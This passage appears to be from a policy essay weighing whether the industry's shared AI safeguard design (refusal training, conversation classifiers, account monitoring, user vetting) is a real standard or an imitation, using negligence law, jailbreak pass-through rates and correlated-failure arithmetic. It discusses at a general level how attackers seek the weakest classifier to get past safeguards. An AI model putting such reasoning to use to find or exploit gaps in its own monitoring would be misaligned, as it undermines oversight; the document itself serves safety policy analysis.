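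Anthropic's latest classifiers are inexpensive, as the radio was, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model. But B also has to include the burden on honest users, such as a biologist whose work the filter interrupts. A court could estimate P for a tug from many past storms. Nobody knows P for an engineered epidemic with any confidence, so a court that tried to apply the formula would have to weigh a fairly well-known B against a guess at P.

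A claimant would face other problems. The immediate cause of the harm would be a criminal, and the developer could argue that the criminal would have got the same help from an open-weight model. A court might be able to settle this from the developer's logs, if there were any. A large attack could also cause more damage than the company could pay for, which makes the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent in the cases that developers worry about most.

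Even so, a lawsuit could give the shared design legal consequences, which the accord lacks, and might also make companies more alike. A cautious lawyer will usually advise a developer to do at least what its rivals do, because doing less invites an unfavorable comparison. The lawyer may see less benefit in doing much more, unless the company's leaders accept Hand's point that a whole industry can be behind.

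### The best case for each answer

There is a strong case for calling the design a standard if the word refers to its four parts: training models to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations, monitoring accounts and vetting users for riskier work. The leading companies now understand what these parts are, and a customer can write them into a contract. Many formal standards began as ordinary practice, and lawmakers find it easier to require something that companies already do.

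The case for calling the shared design an imitation is stronger on performance. Buyers know how long a fire door that meets the 30-minute standard should last, but when they hear that a model has classifiers, they still know almost nothing about how long a skilled attacker would need to get past them. Until there is a common performance standard, a developer can adopt the design's vocabulary with little effort, and the public can't easily tell it from one that has spent a year repairing its filters.

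An imitation can still be a good safeguard. A small developer probably can't pay for thousands of hours of expert attacks on its own experimental design, but it may get much of the benefit quickly by copying a published method. A copy that let through four times as many jailbreak attempts as Anthropic's early classifiers did in testing would still stop most of them. Because attackers can choose the weakest model, the public may gain more protection when a careless company copies a careful one than when the leader improves further.

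Copying can also make it less likely that an attacker finds a developer whose safeguards fail. Suppose four developers use entirely different designs, and a new attack has a 5% chance of breaking each one. The chance that it breaks at least one, which is all an attacker needs, is about 19%. If the four use the same design and the attack breaks either all of them or none, the chance is 5%.

But when the common design fails, all four models fail together, leaving customers no safe one to use while engineers look for a repair. Attackers also have more reason to study a design that protects every leading model, so the chance of failure may rise above 5%. Imitation is therefore most useful when the copied safeguard is good and somebody keeps testing it, since the danger is greatest when companies treat it as finished.

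Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early can make ineffective measures hard to replace, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The danger of acting too early is easiest to see in biology. If Feldman and colleagues are right that filters can't reliably judge new proteins, a rule built around filters would direct money away from vetting scientists, even though vetting might protect people better.

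The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 will need criteria to check developers against. The easiest criteria to write would be a list of the safeguards that leading companies already use. A developer with a poor classifier could then meet the classifier requirement, while one that had removed dangerous knowledge from its training data, and so had less need of a classifier, would have to explain why it didn't have one.
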